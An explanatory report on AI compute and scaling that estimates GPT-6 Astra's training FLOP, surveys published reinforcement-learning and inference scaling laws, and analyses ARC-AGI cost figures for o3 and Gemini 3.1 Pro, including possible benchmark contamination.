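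OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a year later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company described the model as the product of its largest-ever training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. The forecast was right if "largest" refers to compute, but it could also refer to the number of chips. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said Astra was the first model OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 GPUs and declined to discuss its architecture.

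A FLOP estimate also needs the type of chip, the length of the run and the share of peak speed achieved. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) quotes a post in which Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, named the company's Grace Blackwell systems as the hardware. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts the length of the run at 90 to 120 days without giving a source. Its cost figure of $500 million to $1 billion is not separate evidence, because Infobae calculated it from that duration and an assumed price of $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour.

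Each of these chips has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits. If 100,000 of them ran for 90 days at 30 per cent of peak, they would perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Running for 120 days at 40 per cent would bring the total to about 10²⁷. Both figures are well above the 1 to 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP suggested for GPT-4.5. Astra's total would fall below the top of that range only if the chips averaged less than about 13 per cent of peak over 90 days. Even if half the time went to RL at a fifth of the 30 per cent rate, the average would be 18 per cent.

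The forecast was therefore probably correct, but that conclusion depends mainly on the unsourced duration. Astra's run comes to between 216 and 288 million GPU-hours, about the same as Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Astra's advantage in FLOP comes from faster chips, so neither a count of GPUs nor a count of GPU-hours is a useful measure of compute unless the type of chip is known.

Existing data centres could easily have handled a run of this size. Lee (2025) calculated that the largest data centre of December 2025 could complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs every month, or more than 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the estimate for GPT-4 above. Astra is also compatible with Josh You's prediction that no developer would complete a *pretraining* run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027, because its total compute reaches that level only at the top of the range and includes some RL.

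OpenAI's own documents do not narrow the range. In the EU training summary, OpenAI reported more than 10 trillion text tokens, the highest of the three bands on the form. DeepSeek-V3 would have fallen into the same band in 2024. The summary states that Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model, which strongly suggests a new pretraining run. In the launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" without dividing the compute among them. Brockman told Stratechery that much of it went into safety and alignment, a category absent from the estimates for earlier models.

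Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers use for research, training and inference. These totals can put an upper limit on the size of any one training run, but they cannot show how a developer divided its capacity between models, or between pretraining and RL.

Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run, but its results give little support to a return to ranking models by compute. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol. On software engineering, one of the most valuable uses of these models, Astra came second to Fable 5.1, with 164 to Fable's 167.

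## ScaleRL and later public laws for reinforcement learning compute

The charts for o1, o3 and Grok 4 show scores rising with more reinforcement learning (RL), but they can't serve as scaling laws without units on their axes. In October 2025, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues published an equation for RL scaling, with its fitted constants and a compute axis in GPU-hours, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They named the training recipe behind it ScaleRL. The nine authors list affiliations with Meta, the University of Texas at Austin, University College London, the University of California, Berkeley, Harvard University and the company Periodic Labs. All but one either belonged to Meta or did the work there.

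### Learning from checkable answers

This kind of RL needs a pretrained model, which developers usually fine-tune first on written-out solutions, and a set of problems whose answers a program can mark. In the standard ScaleRL setting, one training step works as follows:

1. The software draws 48 problems, and the model writes 16 attempts at each.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives the attempt a reward of 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.
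3. The algorithm subtracts the average reward for that problem from the reward of each attempt. The difference is the attempt's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and those of attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average reward is −0.5, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.5 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.5. A rare success therefore has a strong effect. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

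Researchers measure progress by the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Pretraining loss has a floor but no upper limit, and the laws of 2020 and 2022 describe a long descent towards that floor. A pass rate must lie between 0 and 1, and progress tends to be slow near both ends. A model that almost never succeeds has few good attempts to learn from, and a model near its best learns nothing from most problems because it either always or never solves them.

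### The S-shaped law and its four parameters

Khatri and colleagues therefore fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate on held-out problems and C is the RL compute. The other symbols are constants for a given model, data set and recipe:

- **R₀** is the pass rate before RL.
- **A** is the ceiling, the pass rate that the curve approaches as compute grows without limit.
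- **C_mid** is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- **B** sets the steepness. Going from 10 to 90 per cent of the gain takes 81^(1/B) times as much compute, which is a factor of 81 if B is 1 and only 9 if B is 2.

As with the earlier equations, changing the unit of compute changes only one constant, here C_mid. A reader could therefore work out the ceiling and the steepness from a chart whose compute axis has tick marks but no numbers, provided the run went on long enough to show them.

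An invented example with R₀ = 0.25, A = 0.65, B = 1 and C_mid = 10,000 GPU-hours shows how much the shape of the curve matters. At the midpoint, the pass rate is 0.45 and is rising at a rate of 0.23 per tenfold increase in compute. The last column extends a straight line from that point at the same slope, as a reader of an o1-style chart might.

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | S-curve | Straight line |
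|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 100,000 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.65 | 1.14 |

The last figure is impossible, but the line is badly wrong well before it reaches 1. Between 5,000 and 20,000 GPU-hours, the two predictions differ by less than 0.003, which is too little to detect in a real run. Someone who stopped at 20,000 GPU-hours could not tell from the data whether a hundred times more compute would raise the pass rate to 0.65 or to 0.9 or higher.

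### Which choices moved the ceiling

The ScaleRL study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. Most experiments trained a dense model with 8 billion parameters on a public set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. Khatri and colleagues held out 1,000 of these problems at random and had the model attempt each one 16 times every 100 training steps. They usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit, because scores rise quickly at first and only later follow the fitted curve.

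They began with a baseline close to GRPO and changed one feature at a time, for 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours per run. Several of the changes had a clear effect:

- **Numerical precision.** The software that writes the attempts and the software that updates the parameters calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer reduced the mismatch and raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.
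- **Loss function.** The model's parameters keep changing after it has written an attempt, so the algorithm weights each token by how far its probability has moved since. A method called DAPO stops learning from a token once its probability has moved too far, while CISPO limits the token's weight and goes on learning from it. CISPO reached a much higher ceiling.
- **Choice of problems.** Dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90 per cent of the time raised the ceiling. So did leaving out groups of attempts that were all right or all wrong.
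- **Scheduling.** In the usual arrangement, generating attempts and updating parameters alternate. Letting the two run continuously, with new parameters passed on even in the middle of an attempt, left fewer chips idle. It made training much more efficient and the ceiling slightly higher.

Different ways of rescaling the advantages made hardly any difference.

The team then combined the best options into ScaleRL and reversed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. This time the ceilings all stayed within 0.02 of each other, the margin of error the team had estimated from three repeats of one recipe. The runs differed in efficiency, with B at 2.01 for CISPO and 1.77 for DAPO.

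Whether a choice raises the ceiling or only improves efficiency therefore depends on the rest of the recipe. The study's abstract lists the choice of problems and the scheduling method among the features that mainly affect efficiency, but both also appeared to raise the ceiling in the one-at-a-time comparisons. Higher precision made little difference in the finished recipe for the 8-billion-parameter model, but it helped again when the team trained Llama 4 Scout, Meta's mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters.

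Three changes raised the ceiling even with the full recipe in place: longer answers, larger batches and a larger model.

| Run | Ceiling A | Steepness B | C_mid (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Up to 32,000 tokens per attempt, not 14,000 | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| 2,048 attempts per step, not 768 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

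Longer answers and larger batches each more than quadrupled the compute needed to reach the midpoint, so both look like mistakes in a short test. Scout did not have this drawback, and it surpassed the smaller model's best result with a sixth of the RL compute. Generating 8, 24 or 32 attempts per problem instead of 16, with the total batch held constant, barely changed the curve.

### Predicting the second half of a run

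The longest run trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the data up to 50,000 GPU-hours, and the rest of the run followed the prediction closely. For Scout, a curve fitted to data up to 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000.

The S-curve was also more stable than the kind of power law used for pretraining. The power law gave a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted to the first half of the long run, and 0.74 when the earliest data were left out. The S-curve gave 0.645 both times, close to where the run levelled off.

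These forecasts were easier than they look from the GPU-hours alone. With the published constants, the curve for the longest run had completed 93 per cent of its rise by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98 per cent by 100,000. The whole rise cannot exceed 0.645, so that doubling of compute could add at most about 3 percentage points. For Scout, the data used for the fit ended at about 90 per cent of the rise. The team correctly predicted a plateau from data that already showed most of the bend. That is useful for deciding when to stop a run, but it is a much weaker test than predicting the plateau from the steep part of the curve.

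The forecasts also apply only to runs that remain stable, because the equation does not account for a collapse in performance. The team's version of DeepSeek's recipe broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as a growing share of attempts reached the length limit. When 10 to 15 per cent of attempts reached it, performance typically fell and did not recover.

### The Berkeley test of two laws

A year later, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, compared the S-curve with the straight line familiar from the o1 charts. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, write the line as

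R(C) = R₀ + B_lin log(C/C_ref)

where B_lin is the slope and C_ref the compute at which the line passes through the starting score. They trained Qwen3-14B, a dense model from Alibaba, in two runs. One used 48,000 mathematics problems and the other added 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps, then continued to step 350, which nearly doubled the GPU-hours.

Both laws fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well, so goodness of fit gave almost no reason to prefer either. For five benchmarks in each run, the S-curve explained 86 to 99 per cent of the variation in scores, and the line explained 85 to 98 per cent.

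Over the additional steps, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the line, while the run with coding problems levelled off. The line increasingly overestimated the second run's scores on two mathematics benchmarks, MATH500 and AIME, and on ACPBench, a planning benchmark. Up to about twice the compute, predictions were reliable for mathematics and for the average over all five benchmarks, but less reliable for coding and planning, where individual scores fluctuated more.

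Cheng and colleagues also set a harder task than the ScaleRL study, which drew its test problems from the same collection as its training problems. Their benchmarks came from other sources, and some covered subjects that the training problems did not.

Cheng and colleagues caution against reading the fitted ceiling, A, as a long-run limit, and their results show how little a short run reveals about that limit. For MATH500, the run on mathematics alone gave A = 1.000, the highest value the fitting procedure allowed. For LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the same run also gave A = 1.000, with a midpoint beyond a million GPU-hours, although the fit covered only about 4,000. The run with coding problems gave a LiveCodeBench ceiling of 0.485 when the team measured compute in GPU-hours and 0.380 when they measured it in training steps.

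The slopes are better determined. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about 13 percentage points on AIME 2024 in the first run and 22 in the second. The 16.5 points that Ord read off OpenAI's chart for o1 fall between them. Since 5,000 extra coding problems changed the slope this much, the slope for o1 describes OpenAI's particular training run and can't be treated as a general property of RL.

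Ord's exchange with a reader included the suggestion that lengthening attempts could halve the slope against compute. Attempts did grow longer in the same Berkeley runs, but for most of the benchmarks the slope was only 25 to 30 per cent lower against GPU-hours than against steps.

Cheng and colleagues also offer an explanation for why such simple curves fit. In their theoretical model, a language model first selects a strategy and then carries it out, and RL makes it more likely to select strategies that work. The probability of selecting a working strategy rises along a smooth curve. Both the sigmoid and the line approximate any short stretch of that curve, with an error that grows with the square of the stretch's length. The derivation assumes a single training problem and a language model whose skill at carrying out strategies has stopped improving. The result explains the good fits over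 short ranges but does not support long extrapolations.

### Laws that include the size and pretraining of the model

Each S-curve describes a single model. Two other studies examine how the curve changes from model to model, which matters more to a developer planning a larger model.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. They fitted a power law to L, the share of test problems the model gets wrong:

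log L = −k(N) log C + E(N), where k(N) = K_max/(1 + N₀/N)

N is the number of parameters, and E(N) sets the starting level for a model of that size. The exponent k measures how efficiently the model learns. If k were 0.1, ten times more compute would cut the error rate by about a fifth. Larger models have a higher k, but it levels off towards K_max, and the gains shrink noticeably beyond 32 billion parameters. Constants fitted on models up to 32 billion parameters predicted the learning efficiency of the 72-billion-parameter model well. The same form fitted Meta's Llama 3 models.

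Tan and colleagues also found that, with the total amount of training held constant, showing the model each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, but showing it each problem 100 times led to overfitting.

Taken literally, this law implies that the error rate keeps shrinking towards zero, so the only ceiling is a perfect score. That conflicts with ScaleRL's ceilings of 0.61 to 0.71. The difference is probably due to the length of the runs, since a power law fitted to the first half of ScaleRL's longest run also extrapolated to a perfect score.

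Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, connected RL to the pretraining laws directly. Varying both stages together would be too expensive with ordinary language models, so they used chess. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on the moves of human games, fine-tuned them on sequences of candidate moves, and then applied RL on chess puzzles. Their law for the pass rate is

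R = f(L_pt) + g(N, T)(log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

where L_pt is the pretraining loss, T the number of pretraining tokens, C_RL the RL compute and C_ref a fixed reference amount. The function f gives the score at the reference amount and g the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Models with lower pretraining loss almost always scored higher after RL, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster during RL.

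The law can therefore suggest how to divide a budget. As the total budget grew, the best share for RL rose from about 20 per cent for a 50-million-parameter model to 28 per cent for a 680-million-parameter one. The best number of pretraining tokens stayed close to what a 2022-style law recommends, which suggests that the older laws remain useful as part of a larger calculation. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text, the only size they tested in that setting. They used a straight line instead of an S-curve because most of their runs ended long before a plateau, so the formula for g holds only within the range they studied.

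### How much information RL provides

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) gives a fuller account of the information gap between RL and pretraining. Identifying one token among the 50,000 to 100,000 in a model's vocabulary takes about 16 bits of information, which is the most a model can learn from one token of pretraining text. But much of the text is predictable, so Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits for most of pretraining.

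An attempt that a program marks right or wrong gives the model at most 1 bit of information, however long the attempt is. It gives the full bit only if the model succeeds half of the time. At a success rate of 90 per cent it gives 0.47 bits, and at 1 per cent it gives 0.08. An attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than pretraining. A task that takes an AI agent a million tokens provides about 3 million times less. Ord summarises the reduction in information as a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000 per hour of training.

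He concludes that RL makes models much better at the tasks developers choose for it, but should produce fewer of the unplanned abilities that came from pretraining on text about a wide range of subjects. He cites DeepMind's game-playing agents as a precedent, since training them on one Atari game usually hindered learning another. If he is right, a high score on a targeted benchmark will be weaker evidence of a model's other abilities than it used to be.

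Ord names several weaknesses in his own argument. His figures are upper limits, and a model may learn far less than the limit in either kind of training. A bit about whether a solution works may also be worth more than a bit about the wording of a hasty internet comment. Developers can also give partial credit. For coding problems, the Berkeley team rewarded the share of ten tests that a program passed, which raises the limit from 1 bit per attempt to about 3.5.

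ScaleRL's longest run took the model to its performance ceiling with less than 2 megabytes of information from the marks on its attempts. The run had about 7,400 steps of 2,048 attempts, so at no more than one bit per attempt, the marks contained at most about 15 million bits. The fine-tuning beforehand made four passes over about 8 billion tokens, which at 3 bits per token is more than a thousand times as much information.

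This is less surprising if RL mostly teaches a model which of its existing approaches to use, since picking one of eight approaches takes only 3 bits. Cheng and colleagues found some evidence for this by classifying the strategies in 16 answers to each of 240 questions. RL reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13 per cent of the answers after RL used a strategy that was absent from the original model's answers to the same question. Some of those strategies may have been new, but 16 samples could easily miss one that the original model used rarely.

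The evidence is mixed on whether RL in one subject improves performance in others. After RL on mathematics alone, Qwen3-14B improved on 8 of 14 benchmarks outside mathematics and got worse on 6. Google's Gemma 3, trained on the same problems, improved on 4 and got worse on 10. Tan and colleagues saw only marginal gains in coding and science, and a decline in logic puzzles for the larger models. These results fit Ord's prediction that RL has narrow effects.

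It does not show that the shortage of information is the cause. The Berkeley team also fine-tuned both models on written-out mathematics solutions, which provide feedback on every token. Gemma then got worse on all 14 outside benchmarks and Qwen on 10, often by much more than after RL. Some of these scores fell to zero, which suggests the models had stopped answering in the required format. Even so, the comparison implies that pretraining produces broad abilities because its text covers so many subjects. If so, a developer might get broader results from RL by training on a wider range of tasks.

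### From published runs to frontier runs

ScaleRL's longest run is comparable in size to RL runs from early 2025. Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek used 100,000 H800 GPU-hours, or 3.75 per cent of its pretraining compute, for R1-Zero, a sibling of R1 trained without prior fine-tuning on solutions. At the chip's full 16-bit speed, which no real run sustains, those hours would yield only 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for R1 is therefore too high unless R1 needed far more RL than R1-Zero.

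Frontier RL budgets are far beyond the published range. If half of the 246 million H100-hours that Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4 went to RL, xAI used about 500 times as much compute on it as ScaleRL's longest run did, after adjusting for ScaleRL's faster GB200 chips.

The language-model studies have tested extrapolation along a single run only over factors of about two to three. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss covered a far wider gap and was for a new, larger model, whereas ScaleRL predicts the rest of a run already under way. The nearest RL equivalents to the GPT-4 forecast are Tan and colleagues' prediction for a model about twice the size of their next largest, and the joint law for chess.

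A developer can use the ScaleRL method at a larger scale, since it needs only a stable recipe, a held-out set of problems and the first part of the run. The published constants are of little use there. They apply to one model and one fixed set of mathematics problems, while a leading developer can add new problems, allow longer answers or start from a better model. Each change moves training to a different curve, often with a higher ceiling. A company's chart that covers several generations of models could therefore look like a straight line even if every run levels off. Meta's report on its Muse Spark model, which Cheng and colleagues cite as an example of a log-linear trend, is not by itself evidence against the S-curve.

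Public evidence is thinner still for agents and tools. Khatri and colleagues leave multi-turn training and interaction with an environment to later work. In the Berkeley results, Qwen3-14B's score on a tool-use benchmark fell from 30.9 to 22.7 per cent after RL on mathematics. In one case, the trained model made the single correct tool call, as the original model had, but then invented further exchanges and repeated the call, which counted as a failure. Gemma's score on the same benchmark rose from 43.3 to 52.6 per cent, so the effect of mathematics training on tool use can't be predicted from the mathematics scores.

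The closest study of long sequences of actions comes from games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small networks at Google DeepMind on Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, a survival game. The average game score did not extrapolate well, because the points a game awards do not rise steadily with skill. The team therefore used Elo ratings, which compare agents by how often one outscores the other in the same set of levels. These ratings have no upper limit and rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. In Starpilot, each tenfold increase in compute added about 241 points, which on the usual Elo scale means the stronger agent wins about 80 per cent of the time. Fits on small runs predicted results at up to 100 times the compute, a much longer extrapolation than in any of the language-model studies.

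Even with the new measure, the best network size in Craftax, which generally grew with compute, shrank over part of the range. Zheng and colleagues link this to interference, in which learning one skill temporarily blocks learning another, and argue against expecting scaling laws in every RL environment. An agent that has to browse, write code and operate other software must learn many skills together, and no public study has yet fitted a law to that kind of training.

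## ARC-AGI results and the price of inference compute

Companies charge customers for inference compute, so outsiders can see part of its cost. OpenAI left the numbers off the inference axis of its o1 charts, but ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, publishes dollars per task. Outsiders can use its results to check a forecast of how fast inference would get cheaper, and to see how much information prices can omit.

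### How a model uses more compute on one question

For a given model, the compute behind an answer depends mainly on how many tokens the model writes. The model can use more tokens by writing a longer chain of reasoning, in which later steps can correct earlier ones. It can also attempt the question many times from scratch, and a checker, a vote or a scoring model then picks one answer. Several copies can also work in parallel as agents, dividing the work or exchanging results before one of them answers.

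Greenblatt's 2024 entry for ARC-AGI is a clear case of repeated attempts with a checker. According to ARC Prize, he had GPT-4o write 2,048 short programs for each puzzle and ran them on the puzzle's worked examples to see which reproduced the answers. This method scored 43 per cent, while GPT-4o's direct answers scored 9 per cent or less. Accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of programs.

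Simple probability can produce such a line. If a model solves a problem with probability p at each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has equal numbers of problems with p = 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, where p is the model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt. The model solves 3 per cent of the test with one attempt per problem, 19 per cent with ten, 43 per cent with a hundred, 68 per cent with a thousand and 91 per cent with ten thousand. The score rises in an almost straight line when attempts are plotted on a logarithmic axis, although the model gets no better from one attempt to the next. Each tenfold increase in attempts makes the model likely to solve another group of problems.

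### Three public studies of inference scaling

Brown and colleagues measured such curves on real tests in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs that come with automatic tests, the open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9 per cent at the first attempt and 56 per cent within 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system of the time managed 43 per cent. They described the rise with a law for coverage c, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves:

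c ≈ exp(−a k^−b)

The two SWE-bench figures imply that a is about 1.84 and b about 0.21, and the resulting curve reaches 70 per cent coverage at 2,500 attempts. But coverage is useful only if there is a way to identify the right answer. On mathematics problems without an automatic checker, Brown and colleagues found that the results of majority voting and scoring models stopped improving after a few hundred attempts, even though coverage kept rising.

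Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, studied when extra inference can replace a larger model. They had a version of Google's PaLM 2-S solve competition problems from the MATH dataset, either by revising its own answers or by searching among candidates with a scoring model. Choosing the method based on a problem's difficulty was more than four times as efficient as picking the best of many independent answers. With total FLOP held equal, the small model could beat one about 14 times its size on easier problems, but more pretraining worked better on the hardest ones.

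The terms of that comparison depend on how much people use the model. Pretraining costs 6N FLOP per token and answering costs 2N, so a developer who forgoes a model M times larger can multiply the tokens in each answer by

k = M + 3(M − 1) × D_pre/D_inf

where D_pre is the number of pretraining tokens and D_inf the number of tokens the model would otherwise write over its lifetime. For M = 14, the factor k is 53 if the two are equal. It falls to about 18 if the model writes ten times as many tokens as it was trained on, and rises to about 400 if it writes a tenth as many. No single exchange rate between training and inference can therefore hold for every developer.

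Both studies worked with models that lacked o1's training in long reasoning. Microsoft researchers included such models a year later. Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, compared nine models, among them o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on eight kinds of task:

- competition mathematics from AIME and from a larger olympiad collection
- graduate-level science questions
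- calendar planning
- two computationally hard problems, logical satisfiability and the travelling salesman
- mazes and spatial maps

Training models to reason at length improved results on all the tasks, but by different amounts, and the benefit shrank as problems got harder. Using more tokens did not reliably improve answers. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek-R1 used at least five times as many tokens as Claude 3.7 Sonnet for about the same accuracy.

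The Microsoft team also tested whether an older model could catch up with repeated attempts and a perfect checker. With five attempts, GPT-4o rose from 48.1 to 74.2 per cent on the science questions, close to o3-mini's single-attempt average of 77.7 per cent. On satisfiability problems it rose only from 13.0 to 35.1 per cent, against 96.1 for o3-mini. The satisfiability result is the better guide to what repeated attempts can do, because guessing helps little on those problems. The science questions are multiple choice with four options, so five random guesses would include the right answer 76 per cent of the time. This weakens Balachandran and colleagues' interpretation of the narrow gap in science as a sign that selecting among a conventional model's answers could bring it close to the best reasoning models.

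These studies cover longer reasoning, repeated attempts and revision. They give no scaling law for copies of a model that communicate with each other, as in Meta's Muse Spark, or for agents that act over many turns with tools. They also do not cover software that carries a model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next, which mattered a great deal on the newest ARC-AGI test.

### Three prices for one run of o3

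François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes each task as a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The solver gets two tries. The tasks need no specialist knowledge, and two people who tried the original private set scored 97 and 98 per cent.

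In December 2024, OpenAI gave ARC Prize early access to o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports o3's results on the semi-private set, 100 puzzles that ARC Prize keeps off the internet but has to send to companies' models to test them. OpenAI chose two levels of compute for the test, 6 and 1,024 samples per puzzle.

ARC Prize didn't know what OpenAI would charge for o3, so it estimated the cost from another model's price, and it has since changed which model it uses twice. At first it withheld the price of the larger run and said only that the run used 172 times as much compute as the smaller one. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) lists a cost of $6,677 for the smaller configuration on the 400 public puzzles, which works out to $60 per million tokens. In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, which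 was about ten times higher. *OpenAI's o3 costs way, way more than you think* (Gülen, 2025) reports that the estimate for the larger run had risen from about $3,000 to about $30,000 per puzzle. In December 2025, ARC Prize switched again, to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens.

| | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7 per cent | 87.5 per cent |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
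| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Cost at $60 per million tokens | $20 | $3,400 |
| Cost at $600 per million tokens | $200 | $34,000 |
| Cost at $80 per million tokens | $27 | $4,560 |

The computation is the same in the last three rows. At the highest price, the smaller run would have cost about $20,000 in total, exceeding the $10,000 limit of the public leaderboard on which ARC Prize had ranked it first. The price per task depends on a company's price list as well as on the compute. Tokens are therefore the safer unit where a tester reports them.

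The larger run also gained little from its extra compute. It used 172 times as much and scored 11.8 percentage points higher, or 5.3 points for each tenfold increase. That is close to the 5 points per tenfold increase that o1 gained on AIME from voting over 64 answers.

### Why the chart could not compare o3 with o1

ARC Prize's chart shows o1 scoring between 25 and 32 per cent and o3 scoring 88 per cent, an apparent enormous advance in three months. In his January 2025 essay for Forethought, Ord pointed out that the two models never appeared at the same cost. At its smaller setting, o3 had over ten times as much inference compute as o1's low-compute version, and at its larger setting it had over a thousand times as much. A reader could draw a line through each model's points, but would have to guess how o1 would have done with o3's budget.

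OpenAI had trained the version of o3 that ARC Prize tested on 75 per cent of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles. ARC Prize did not have a version without this training to compare it with, so it could not determine how much of the gain came from training on similar puzzles.

OpenAI's release of o3 in April 2025 provided part of the missing comparison. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that this model was different from the one tested in December, was not directly trained on ARC-AGI, and had access to less inference compute. It scored 41 per cent at the low reasoning setting and 53 per cent at medium. At the high setting, it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82 per cent of those right. ARC Prize left the high-setting result off its leaderboard because the answers that came back first were more often correct.

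o3 was therefore a real improvement on o1, but the score of 88 per cent belongs to a system that customers could never use. Its cost was always an estimate of what OpenAI might have charged.

### Ord's price forecast against Gemini 3.1 Pro

Ord used the $3,000 estimate to judge how far ahead of its time the December result was. He took two trends from Epoch AI: better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3 each year, and compute itself was getting about 1.4 times cheaper. Together they make a given result about 4 times cheaper each year. To match the $3 that a person would cost, o3's price had to fall by a factor of 1,000, and

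log 1,000 / log 4 ≈ 5 years

On this view, an ordinary budget would buy performance like o3's in 2030. Ord listed several uncertainties, including whether trends in training efficiency also apply to inference. His best guess was that AI systems would exceed 88 per cent at human-level cost in less than six years, though he still expected it to take years.

It took little more than one. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, and the blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, quotes ARC Prize's result on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1: 98 per cent at $0.52 per task. Ord's outer limit held, but the calculation behind it was far too slow. How slow depends on which price for o3 one starts from:

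| Starting point in December 2024 | Fall in price to $0.52 | Time needed at 4 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 87.5 per cent at $3,000 | 5,800-fold | 6.2 years |
| 87.5 per cent at $4,560 | 8,800-fold | 6.5 years |
| 87.5 per cent at $30,000 | 58,000-fold | 7.9 years |
| 75.7 per cent at $26 | 50-fold | 2.8 years |

The bottom row explains much of the error. o3's curve was nearly flat at the top, where each extra 5.3 points required ten times the compute. There, a new model that scores 5.3 points higher at every budget makes a given score ten times cheaper, and a 12-point gain makes it more than 170 times cheaper. A modest improvement in a model can therefore look like a huge drop in price. Starting from the cheaper o3 configuration, the price fell about 50-fold in 14 months, which is still much faster than Ord's trend but far less dramatic.

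Specialised systems also suggest that the puzzles never needed thousands of dollars of compute. In December 2024, ARC Prize noted that a large ensemble of cheap contest entries could already reach 81 per cent on its fully private puzzles. CompressARC, a later program with only 76,000 parameters and no pretraining, solves 20 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card. Forecasters relying on general trends could not have predicted how far the cost of solving one particular kind of puzzle would fall.

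### Practice on similar puzzles

The fall in price may also overstate progress because newer models have probably learned from ARC-AGI data. Chollet and colleagues found evidence of this in the output of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a slower and more expensive mode of Gemini 3.1 Pro's predecessor. ARC Prize's prompt contains only grids of whole numbers and does not mention ARC-AGI or colours. Yet the model's reasoning referred to a green 3 and a magenta 6, the colours ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers, so it must have been trained on data in that format.

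A model can know the format without knowing the answers, since the semi-private puzzles are not published. But ARC Prize's public and private puzzles are similar, so a model that has practised on many of the public ones can do better on the private ones without memorising them. Chollet and colleagues believe this is happening with both ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, though they cannot measure the size of the effect or tell whether companies intended it. They add that there is some risk of the semi-private puzzles leaking, because ARC Prize has to send them to companies' servers. The o3 model that produced the December score had also practised directly on ARC-AGI, so Gemini is not the only model with this advantage.

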